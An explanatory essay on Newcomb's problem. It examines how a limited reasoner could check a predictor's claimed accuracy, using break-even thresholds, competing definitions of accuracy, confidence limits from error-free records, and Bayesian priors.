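# Verifying a Newcomb Predictor: What a Limited Reasoner Can Learn About a Predictor's Accuracy

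## Newcomb's problem and the predictor you are asked to believe in

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. You must choose whether to take one box or two after a very good predictor of human choices has acted on a forecast of what you will do. Two respectable ways of reasoning give opposite advice, and Neal (2026) remarks in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have brought no consensus. Most of the debate is about which advice to follow, and much less of it is about how you could have learned that the predictor is accurate.

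Neal, a statistician, sets out the order of events. You first spend a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may take any measurement that doesn't change how you think. It then forecasts whether you will take one box or both. A transparent box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second, opaque box if it expects you to take that box alone, and leaves it empty if it expects you to take both. After that, nobody can change the contents. You then go into another room, with ample time and paper to think on, and either take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). You need the ample time because, if you did all your thinking before the predictor filled the boxes, your thinking might influence the forecast, and the two ways of reasoning might no longer disagree.

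| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two arguments

The case for one-boxing is that your choice is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. If you take only the opaque box, a good predictor probably foresaw that, so the million is probably there. If you take both, it probably foresaw that too, so you will probably get only $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalizes this reasoning. It recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, in the words of Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection on the problem. To compare acts, you weight each payoff by its probability given that you perform the act. For a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick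 Did for Decision Theory*, calculate an expected payoff of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that the million is already in the opaque box or already absent. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore whatever the act merely indicates about things it cannot influence. If p is your probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more whatever p is, so you don't need to work p out.

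Schmidtz and Wright trace part of the clash to how one draws the table. If the columns are "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", two-boxing no longer wins in both. When the predictor is correct, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000; when it is mistaken, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Reasoning column by column goes wrong when your act affects which column you are in. But a probability that changes with your act can also mislead, if the act has no effect on the outcome itself. In Nozick's example, Joe's father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease that goes with a bent for academic life, or Tom, who did not have it. Joe would like to be an academic. Becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is his father, but it cannot make Tom his father, and Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose a career for that reason. Two-boxers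 likewise think that taking only the opaque box may be evidence that it holds $1,000,000, but cannot put the money there.

One-boxers reply that people who take one box end up with more money. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the one-boxer asks the two-boxer why he isn't rich if he is so rational, and the two-boxer answers that it's hardly his fault if the predictor rewards irrational dispositions. Both accept that one-boxers leave richer, but they disagree about whether this gives someone whose box is already full or empty a reason to take only that box.

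### How accurate the predictor has to be

EDT's advice depends on the predictor's accuracy, and the point at which the advice changes is easy to find. Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, the same whether you take one box or two. Write K for the sure prize and M for the predicted one. One-boxing is worth R × M. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × M + K, because you always collect K and you collect M only if the predictor has erred. One-boxing is better when

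R × M > (1 − R) × M + K,

which rearranges to

R > (1 + K/M) / 2.

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the ratio K/M is 0.001 and the break-even accuracy is 0.5005, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a slightly more general version of the same formula. He lets the predictor be more accurate for one kind of chooser than for the other, and R becomes the average of the chooser's estimates of the two accuracies. He remarks that .5005 is "not a very high standard of reliability". Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, so for him the figure only marks where the two theories start to disagree.

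The threshold is low because one prize is much larger than the other. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) cut the larger prize to $10,000, which makes the ratio 10 to 1 and raises the break-even accuracy to 0.55. If the two prizes were equal, the break-even accuracy would be 1, and even a perfect predictor would give you no reason to give up the guaranteed prize.

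Nozick wanted a far better predictor than the formula requires. He wrote that it was crucial for the predictor to be "almost certain to be correct", and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. But EDT favors one-boxing at 0.6, where its expected value is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about people and that many would one-box at 0.6. He offers no survey, but he can point to a number of philosophers who discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. Gallow's version has a predictor who is right only 60 percent of the time. According to Leslie (1991), opinions vary widely, and some people would two-box given the slightest chance of an error, while others would still one-box if the predictor were wrong 15 percent of the time.

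### The records that authors invent

Authors stipulate that the predictor is accurate, but they differ in how much evidence they stipulate for it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives no evidence, stipulating only that the predictor is highly accurate and that the agent is aware of the setup. Nozick stipulates that you have "enormous confidence" in the being and sketches a history to support it. The being has often predicted your own choices correctly, with no failure that you know of, and has often been right about other people in this very situation, many of them similar to you. Schmidtz and Wright describe a history of being correct 90 percent of the time, but explain in a footnote that they supplied the number themselves to have something to calculate with.

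Later versions tend to replace Nozick's history with a count. The predictor in Yudkowsky's essay is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been correct on each of 100 observed occasions. Arbital's online reference article *Newcomb's Problem* describes 67 previous experiments without an error, and uses the number to quantify both the claim and "how we know it". Mackie doesn't specify a number, but the predictor has been right about everyone who has played so far. A Harvard blog post, *Newcomb's Paradox*, goes up to a billion plays.

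All of these numbers are made up, and the usual arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing don't depend on which of them you pick. They would matter to someone who wanted to check the predictor, because sixty-seven successes and a billion successes support different claims about its accuracy. Neither count comes with information about who kept it, how the players were chosen, or whether the games were honest. Nozick's history is vaguer, but it includes the fact that the predictor has been right about you, which the counts leave out.

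### Whether the premise is open to question

Many decision theorists would say that all this is irrelevant. A thought experiment fixes its premises so that people can argue about what follows from them, and the predictor's reliability is a premise, just like the sum in the transparent box. On Gallow's account, James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, discusses the problem mainly to find out which theory of rational choice is correct. For that purpose, it hardly matters how the chooser came to believe that the predictor is reliable. Neal makes it a condition that participants know the accuracy R on evidence they consider strong enough to let them ignore, while deliberating, the possibility that they are mistaken.

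Lewis had a further answer for people who would rather not rely on intuitions about "goofball cases". Suppose two prisoners in separate rooms are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other declines the $1,000. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and for each prisoner it is also a Newcomb problem, with the partner's choice serving as the prediction. The partner is a rough replica of the prisoner, facing the same choice. With a threshold of .5005, the replica can be very rough.

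Mackie concluded, in a passage that Neal quotes, that no conceivable kind of situation satisfies everything one would naturally take the paradox to specify. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal also quotes, asked for a full description of a decision problem with "a convincing explanation of how and why" a rational person could have the conditional probabilities it requires. He doubts that anyone can provide one because, as Gallow explains the argument, in realistic cases you could gather all the readily available information about the prediction before you chose. You would then learn nothing more about the prediction from your choice, and EDT would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of conditional expected utility underlies the EDT calculation, also eventually denied that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision problem. According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive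 Illusion*, he compared it to Escher's staircase, on which you keep climbing and arrive where you started.

Neal offers his own scenarios as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge, and they need only a moderately accurate predictor. A predictor who sorts people into categories and knows how each category tends to choose could plausibly exceed 0.5005 accuracy using ordinary statistics. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, which is impossible with present technology and perhaps with any technology.

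The forum post *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* argues that doubting the premise is not refusing to play, because there is more than one way to accept a strange premise. Someone who meets a talking lion may conclude that lions now talk or may look for a hidden speaker, and either way they accept that a voice came from the lion. The post also asks what you would think if the predictor were a PhD student from the local university with exactly the same record. Most people would probably trust the student less, and if so, some of their confidence in Omega comes from the name rather than the record. The post goes too far when it concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about Omega and not about the boxes. Lewis accepted a predictor of any reliability and still took both boxes. Gallow, replying to a different author, makes the general point that CDT's verdict is the same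 whether or not your choice is predictable.

So the stipulation lets decision theorists compare EDT with CDT without asking where R came from. It doesn't help a person who actually finds two boxes and has heard about 100 successes, because that person has only the record and has to judge from it how accurate the predictor is.

### Skill, omniscience and what "verify" can mean

The story requires the predictor to be good at only one kind of forecast, so picturing it as all-knowing makes the task look harder than it is. William Lane Craig, a philosopher of religion, uses the problem to illustrate divine foreknowledge, and a god who foresees everything would certainly fill the boxes correctly. But Neal requires the predictor to be part of the physical world and unable to see the future directly. Nozick's own rules also fit a limited being better than an omniscient one. If the predictor expects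 you to decide at random, say by tossing a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. A being who could foresee the coin toss wouldn't need this rule. Arbital drops the rule and lets Omega predict coin tosses, so you have to believe in a stronger predictor.

People do seem to want evidence of the larger power. The forum post describes a friend who, when given the problem, took both boxes without much hesitation but said she would switch to one if there were another, unrelated observation of Omega-like ability. Such a feat might reasonably raise her opinion of Omega, but she needs to know how often Omega is right about people choosing between boxes, and the feat would be only indirect evidence of that.

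"Verify" is also ambiguous. It can mean becoming certain. Neal declines to discuss a perfect predictor partly because, even if one were physically possible, it is hard to see how a participant could be absolutely certain of having met one. In ordinary inquiry, people settle for good grounds to think that the accuracy exceeds a stated figure, and acknowledge a small risk of being wrong. That level of confidence is easy to confuse with the accuracy itself. Being 99 percent sure that a predictor is right at least 90 percent of the time is different from being sure that it is right 99 percent of the time.

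A person who only has to choose well may need much less than either. Suppose you give a 1 percent chance to the hypothesis that the predictor is 90 percent accurate, and otherwise think that it fills the boxes by tossing a coin. Your probability that it is right about you is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.504, provided that nothing else you know sets you apart from other players. That is above the threshold of 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing, by $504,000 to $497,000. With Mackie's smaller prize, EDT favours one-boxing only if you give the 90 percent hypothesis a chance of more than one in eight.

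Someone who follows CDT needs no evidence about the predictor's accuracy, but must be sure that the choice cannot affect the contents of the box. According to the forum post, the philosopher Ninan argued in 2006 that a player could not rationally be certain of this, and that one-boxing then becomes the right choice even by CDT's standard. For anyone who, like Nozick, sees a real puzzle only when the predictor is almost certain to be right, 0.504 is too low. That person needs good evidence that the accuracy is very close to 1.

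## Saying exactly what accuracy is claimed

"Right 95 percent of the time" could refer to at least four different figures. It could mean overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right. It could mean accuracy among one-boxers, which is how often the predictor was right about people who took only the opaque box, or accuracy among two-boxers, which is how often it was right about people who took both. It could also mean the share of "one box" predictions that came true.

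These figures can differ greatly. Suppose 95 of every 100 people take one box, and the predictor predicts "one box" every time without examining anybody.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the opaque box | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| Took both boxes | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 100 | 0 | 95% |

Suppose a predictor is right 95 percent of the time overall, and 95 percent of its "one box" predictions come true, but it always puts the million in the opaque box. One-boxers then leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. The predictor's record gives you no reason to one-box, even if you follow evidential decision theory, because taking one box is no evidence that the million is there.

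Lewis's version of the break-even formula shows what went wrong. If R₁ is the accuracy among one-boxers and R₂ the accuracy among two-boxers, EDT favors one-boxing when

R₁ + R₂ > 1 + K/M,

which is 1.001 with the usual prizes. Overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. In the example R₁ + R₂ is exactly 1, as it is for any predictor whose forecasts have nothing to do with the choices. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is how much more often one-boxers find the million than two-boxers do.

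Overall accuracy is the average of R₁ and R₂, weighted by how many players make each choice. If players split evenly, it equals the simple average of the two, and an overall accuracy of 95 percent is all a follower of EDT needs for the formula. If 95 of 100 players one-box, an overall accuracy of 95 percent is compatible with any accuracy among two-boxers from 0 to 100 percent.

The figures can also differ for a predictor with real skill. Neal imagines a population in which four-fifths of people are in a group where 5 percent one-box, and the rest are in a group where 55 percent do. The predictor says "both" for everyone in the larger group and "one box" for everyone in the smaller. He calculates that it is right about 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. On the same numbers, its overall accuracy is 87 percent, and only 55 percent of its "one box" predictions come true.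 An honest advertiser could quote any of these figures. Saying "both" for everyone would have been right 85 percent of the time, only two percentage points below the predictor's overall accuracy.

### Levi's objection and the demand for equal accuracy

Isaac Levi argued in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) that the usual description of the predictor doesn't settle the probabilities you need. Schmidtz and Wright describe his point in a footnote. "Right 90 percent of the time" can naturally be read to mean that if the predictor predicted you would take one box, there is a 90 percent chance that you will. EDT instead needs the chance that it predicted one box given that you take one box, and Levi proved that the first probability doesn't entail the second.

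For instance, suppose the predictor predicts one-boxing for 900 of 1,000 players and two-boxing for the other 100, and 90% of each kind of prediction is correct. Then 820 players take one box, and the predictor was right about 810 of them. The other 180 take both boxes, and it was right about only 90 of them, so half of the two-boxers find a million dollars. EDT would still recommend one-boxing. But if the predictor predicted two-boxing for only ten of 100,000 players, again with 90% of each kind of prediction correct, two-boxers would find the million almost as often as one-boxers, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

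Neal reads Levi as talking about overall accuracy, which leads to the same complaint that EDT has no determinate answer if that is all you know. He replies that we can require what is missing. His condition (i) says that the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take both. He thinks this is the natural requirement because it concerns the predictor's skill, regardless of how many people choose each way. The predictor who always says "one box" fails it, and a predictor with no skill can meet it only at R = 0.5.

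That answer is enough for an author, who can stipulate whatever the problem needs. Schmidtz and Wright also adopt the standard reading and leave Levi's caveat implicit. But someone checking an actual record has to ask how the record keeper counted.

Condition (i) also requires more than EDT does. Neal assumes equal accuracy mainly for simplicity, and he allows a small tolerance around R. To satisfy the condition exactly, the predictor in his two-group example has to make some predictions at random. It still predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group, but now also does so about 14 percent of the time for people in the larger group. Its accuracy is then 77 percent for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so its overall accuracy falls from 87 to 77 percent. Only about 37 percent of its one-boxing predictions are now correct, a figure that on its own would make a fairly good predictor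 look bad.

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky avoided the ambiguity in a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses. They told participants that 92 percent of the people who chose only the closed box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17 percent of those who chose both. Although the program said to have made the predictions was fictional, the claim included both probabilities that EDT uses, and neither depends on how many people chose each way.

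### One problem or two games

Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that the description is incomplete in a deeper way, because it fits two different games. They name the games after two imaginary players, Fearful and Realist. In both games, you decide how likely you are to take one box. In Fearful's game, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given what you choose. If it makes its predictions match your choices, you do best to take only the opaque box. In Realist's game, your choice is independent of the prediction, and the predictor controls only how often it makes each prediction. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the predictor does.

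Their proof that you can't be playing both games at once is short. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, greater than one-half, whichever choice you make. Let z be the probability that you take both boxes. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | You take one box | You take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted one box | α(1 − z) | (1 − α)z |
| Predicted both boxes | (1 − α)(1 − z) | αz |

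If your choice is independent of the prediction, the ratio of the left entry to the right entry must be the same in both rows. Unless z is 0 or 1, you can cancel (1 − z)/z from both ratios, which leaves α/(1 − α) = (1 − α)/α. That holds only if α is one-half, which contradicts the assumption. So your choice can be independent of the prediction only if z is 0 or 1, which means you make the same choice every time.

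The contradiction arises at 51 percent accuracy as well as at 100 percent, so Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone says which game you are playing. Their analysis would apply equally if the predictor made its "prediction" after your choice, or even watched you choose. In that case, Realist would be assuming that you can hide your choice from an observer.

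Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. He adds that a prediction can depend statistically on your choice without depending on it causally, and that two-boxers need only causal independence. This seems right. Lewis took both boxes however reliable the predictor was, so he was not playing Realist's game. Accuracy also matters within Fearful's game, since Fearful should take both boxes if α is below 0.5005.

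You can look in a record of past games for a correlation between predictions and choices. If they are correlated, one-boxers should find the million more often than two-boxers. But a correlation across all the players may not hold for each player separately.

### Who the errors fall on

Two predictors could both be right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, but in different ways. The first goes by each person's initial inclination, and one person in ten ends up choosing against it. The second judges everyone correctly and then reverses one answer in ten at random. A list showing only which predictions were right or wrong would look the same for both.

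If you are someone who abandons their first inclination, the first predictor will be wrong about you, so you will get nothing if you take one box and $1,001,000 if you take both. The second predictor is 90 percent likely to be right about you whatever sort of person you are. You could tell them apart by sorting the record by kind of player and checking whether the errors cluster. Having the same people play many times would help, because the first predictor would tend to be always right or always wrong about a given person, while the second would be wrong about one time in ten. But Neal's version probably rules out repeated play, so that nobody has a reason to choose with future games in mind. Neal's condition (k) also requires that nothing you know about yourself should change the probability that the prediction is right, given your choice.

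A predictor's errors can also come from randomness in the players' choices. In another of Neal's examples, every player uses a randomizing device that the predictor can't foresee. Half of them set it to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. (Nozick's rule about random choosers doesn't apply here.) The predictor can tell the two halves apart perfectly, so it predicts "one box" for the first half and "both" for the second. It is right about 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers, which satisfies condition (i). But if you know that you have set your device to 0.8, you can deduce that the million is in the box, whichever way the device comes out. Taking one box is therefore correlated with finding the million across all the players, even though you learn nothing about your own box from your device's result.

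### What you would have found otherwise

Suppose Ann took one box and found $1,000,000. A two-boxer will say that if she had taken both, she would have found $1,001,000, because the money was already there. A one-boxer may say she would have found $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice. The record can't settle this, because it shows only what Ann found when she took one box. It includes other people who took both, but the predictor may have had good reason to make a different forecast about them. Adding more games doesn't help, because each one shows only the result of the choice the player made.

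Schmidtz and Wright discuss a similar gap in the case of smoking. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, which could be because smoking causes cancer or because, as Fisher hypothesized, a gene causes both. The same statistics fit both explanations, but abstaining would have lowered a smoker's risk only if smoking is the cause. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that you can know all the payoffs and probabilities and still not know enough to choose. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, and they think there is reason to take one box if you can't rule such influence out. With the usual prizes, a chance of more than one in a thousand that taking both boxes would itself cost you the million outweighs the extra $1,000.

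For smoking, an experimenter could in principle settle the question by randomly assigning people to smoke or abstain. After the predictor had filled the boxes, an experimenter could also randomly assign people to take one box or both, to test whether the contents respond to the act of taking. But the players would no longer be making their own choices, which are what the predictor is supposed to foresee.

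### The claim to put to the test

The claim also has to specify what accuracy the players believe the predictor has, because, as Neal points out, their behavior may depend on the figure they have heard. A predictor might be at most 0.65 accurate when players believe the figure is 0.7, and at most 0.6 accurate when they believe it is 0.65. Neal expects that a predictor could achieve some accuracy above 0.5005 even when players believe that figure, but he calls this an empirical question. The claim also needs a rule for scoring predictions about players who choose by tossing coins. Neal mentions the option of counting "one box" as correct for anyone who gives one-boxing a probability of at least one-half, provided that an observer can tell what probability the person used.

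Before counting anything, then, a checker should ask for a statement like this one:

> The players are adult volunteers who play once, for $1,000 and $1,000,000, and believe the predictor is 90 percent accurate. The predictor makes a forecast for every player and fills the boxes before the player begins to deliberate. It is right about at least 90 percent of those who take one box and at least 90 percent of those who take both. Both figures are at least 85 percent within each group on an attached list, which includes philosophy students and people who say they changed their minds. A forecast for anyone who chooses by tossing a coin counts as an error.

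The numbers and groups are only examples, but if the statement didn't specify any, two people could count the same games and disagree about whether the predictor had passed. The statement doesn't cover what any player would have found if they had chosen differently, because counting games cannot show that.

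## What a run of correct predictions shows

Suppose 100 people have played and the predictor was right about all of them. Assume for now that the record is honest and complete, although cheating or selective reporting could also produce a perfect record. Assume also that the games were independent and that the predictor had the same chance of error for everyone who made the same choice.

The observed accuracy is 100 percent, but the true accuracy could easily be lower. A predictor who errs once in 200 games on average would get through 100 games without an error 61 percent of the time. The record is stronger evidence against high error rates, because a predictor who often errs would rarely have a perfect record over 100 games.

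### The highest error rate that fits the record

If the error rate is e, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any error rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the highest rate they would not reject:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is about 4.4 percent for the 67 successes in Arbital's version and about 3.0 percent for the 100 successes in Yudkowsky's essay. By this standard, Omega might still mispredict one person in 34 after those 100 successes. Even the billion plays in the Harvard blog post would leave a limit of three errors per billion.

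For small e, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of its examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The limit is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, so the new agent could cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, but restrict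 it to samples of more than 30.

The 95 percent means that if you calculated limits this way for many predictors, the true error rate would be no higher than the limit for at least 95 percent of them. It doesn't follow that this predictor has a 95 percent chance of an error rate below 3 percent. To calculate that chance, you would also have to say how plausible each error rate was before the first game.

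You also have to calculate the limit separately for each choice, since EDT uses both accuracies. If 90 of the 100 players took one box and 10 took both, the limit is 3.3 percent for one-boxers and about 26 percent for two-boxers. To be 95 percent confident of both limits at once, you could allow a 2.5 percent risk for each, which raises the limits to 4.0 and 31 percent. If nobody had taken both boxes, the record would set no limit on the error rate for two-boxers.

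### Enough games to choose, and enough to show near-perfection

How many games a checker needs depends heavily on the accuracy to be shown. These are the shortest error-free runs that put the accuracy for one choice above a given figure at 95 percent confidence:

| Accuracy to show | Successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5005 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

Correct predictions for five one-boxers and five two-boxers are therefore enough to put both accuracies above the break-even figure. The ten games together are stronger evidence than either set of five, because a predictor whose two accuracies average 0.5005 or less would get all ten right less than once in a thousand attempts.

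Showing an accuracy of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 correct predictions for each choice, with no mistakes, or 60,000 games in total if players split evenly between the choices. At one game an hour, day and night, that would take almost seven years. Arbital's Omega never plays with the same person twice, so the games would also need 60,000 different players, or 300,000 if only one player in ten took both boxes. A single mistake on one choice would raise the number of games needed for that choice to about 47,000.

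The same arithmetic applies when software engineers certify programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take an expected 1,141,550 years, and testing 10,000 copies until the first failure would still take 114 years. A single failure would also give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

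The number of times the system has to respond matters, not the number of hours that pass. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Nobody could speed up a Newcomb game this way, because the players need ample time to think, but many could play at once in separate rooms.

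A better statistical method wouldn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the difficulty is too little information, and that anyone relying only on the record of failures has to watch for a very long time. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A predictor could have similarly rare faults. For example, it might fail on a kind of person it meets once in 10,000 games, and 100 games would be unlikely to include such a person.

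They also point out that repairing a program after a failure may introduce a new fault. The only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without a failure from that source. A predictor that revises its method after a mistake puts the checker in the same position. The predictor's earlier successes are evidence of the new method's accuracy only if the checker has some reason to think the revision did no harm.

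Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review twenty years on, say that the main doubt can then become whether the test equipment works and correctly identifies failures. They also deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence that people can practically collect. Their example of an extreme claim is a British reactor design whose protection system must fail no more than once in a billion demands. To show the same reliability for a predictor, a checker would need about three billion successes for each choice, or six billion players in total, which is most of the people alive.

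### What the record makes probable

To get from the record to a probability, you need a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible accuracies before you see any games. Laplace's answer to this kind of problem was to treat every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If q is the accuracy for one of the choices, n straight successes make each value of q more or less plausible in proportion to qⁿ. Averaging over all the values gives the probability that the next prediction will be right:

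(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Starting with a uniform prior over the predictor's accuracy is as if you had seen one success and one failure before the record began. After 67 successes in a row, the probability that the next prediction is correct is 98.6 percent, and after 100 it is 99.0 percent.

After n correct predictions, the same prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m will all be right. After 100 successes, the chance is 99 percent for the next prediction, about 50 percent for the next 100, and only 1 percent for the next 10,000. The chance falls toward zero as m grows, so under this prior the predictor is almost certain to make a mistake eventually.

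No number of correct predictions can raise the probability that the predictor is perfectly accurate above zero, because the prior spreads its probability over a continuous range of accuracies and so gives any single value, including 1, a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. You may still come to believe that the accuracy is above 0.9999, or above any other figure short of 1.

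Perfection can become probable only if you gave it some probability to begin with. Suppose you start with a 1 percent chance that the predictor is perfect and spread the other 99 percent evenly over all accuracies. A perfect predictor is certain to get 100 successes. The alternatives have, on average, a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. The probability of perfection becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/101),

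or about 50 percent. But most of the alternatives it has beaten were poor predictors. If you had already been confident that the accuracy was at least 0.99, and had spread the 99 percent evenly between 0.99 and 1, the same 100 games would hardly have changed your mind.

| Successes in a row | Perfect, if the alternatives range from 0 to 1 | Perfect, if the alternatives range from 0.99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
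| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

A short run of correct predictions is enough to distinguish a perfect predictor from a bad one, but distinguishing it from an excellent one takes a very long run. The 50 percent figure therefore depends as much on the choice of alternative predictors as on the 100 games.

Laplace's even spread isn't a neutral starting point either. Winkler and colleagues compare several priors that statisticians use to represent a lack of information, and find that they lead to very different estimates when a record contains no failures. One common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1. After 100 successes, it gives an error probability of 0.5 percent for the next game, about half of what Laplace's rule gives. Both priors start with a 50 percent chance that the predictor is worse than a coin toss, which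 few people would believe about Omega.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known. For the new contrast agent, they start with an expected risk equal to the old agent's and a 95 percent chance that the risk is less than five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95 percent upper limit on the risk is 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent by the rule of three. Someone meeting the first predictor from another galaxy has no comparable earlier case, so two sensible people could start with very different estimates of its accuracy.

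### Choosing between the boxes takes only an average

A follower of EDT doesn't have to settle how accurate the predictor is. Suppose you give probability p₁ to the accuracy r₁, p₂ to r₂, and so on, and your own choice tells you nothing about which of them is the true one. With M for the large prize, one-boxing is then worth

p₁r₁M + p₂r₂M + …,

which is M multiplied by your average accuracy. Two-boxing likewise depends only on the average. If you expect different accuracies for the two choices, you take the average for each and use Lewis's version of the formula.

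Suppose one predictor is known to be right 75 percent of the time, and another is equally likely to be perfect or to be tossing a coin. Both have an expected accuracy of 75 percent. With either one, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing, even though you know much more about the first predictor.

In the record with 90 one-boxers and 10 two-boxers, Laplace's rule gives accuracies of 98.9 percent for one-boxers and 91.7 percent for two-boxers. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth about $989,000 and two-boxing about $84,000. With the pessimistic limits on the error rates, 3.3 and 26 percent, one-boxing is still worth more, at about $967,000 compared with $260,000. If you think there is a 1 percent chance that the predictor is perfect, and spread the rest evenly over the other possible accuracies, 100 successes for each choice raise the predictor's expected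 accuracy to 99.5 percent, compared with 99.0 percent if you had ruled perfection out.

Replacing the average with a cautious limit can do harm. The interest of Winkler and colleagues in the subject began when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the rate of false alarms, the answer was 1.8 percent. Using the average rate, which took account of expert opinion about the test, it was 5.3 percent. The limit was supposed to be conservative, but it made the danger look about a third as large. (It would not have mattered with Newcomb's usual prizes, where the margin is so wide.)

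Winkler and colleagues point out that to decide whether to run more trials, you need the whole range of possibilities, not just the average. Watching more games with the predictor known to be 75 percent accurate would be a waste of time. With the other predictor, you might learn that it only tosses a coin, in which case EDT would recommend taking both boxes and you would gain $1,000. Since there is a 50 percent chance of that, finding out for certain is worth $500 on average.

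Under causal decision theory, an agent should take both boxes however long the predictor's record of correct predictions, provided the choice can't affect what the boxes contain.

### Whether a perfect predictor poses a different problem

EDT recommends taking only the opaque box whether the predictor is perfect or right 9,999 times in 10,000, and CDT recommends taking both boxes in either case. Some people would take both boxes with the nearly perfect predictor but only the opaque box with the perfect one, and on one reading Nozick was among them. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to let infallibility make this difference, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. By an infallible predictor he means one who is certainly correct in fact, not necessarily one who could not have been wrong.

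The arithmetic of EDT supports him. When the accuracy rises from 0.9999 to 1, the value of one-boxing rises from $999,900 to $1,000,000, and the value of two-boxing falls from $1,100 to $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing therefore grows by $200. A rise from 0.6 to 0.6001 would add the same amount, and hardly anyone would think that this change created a different problem.

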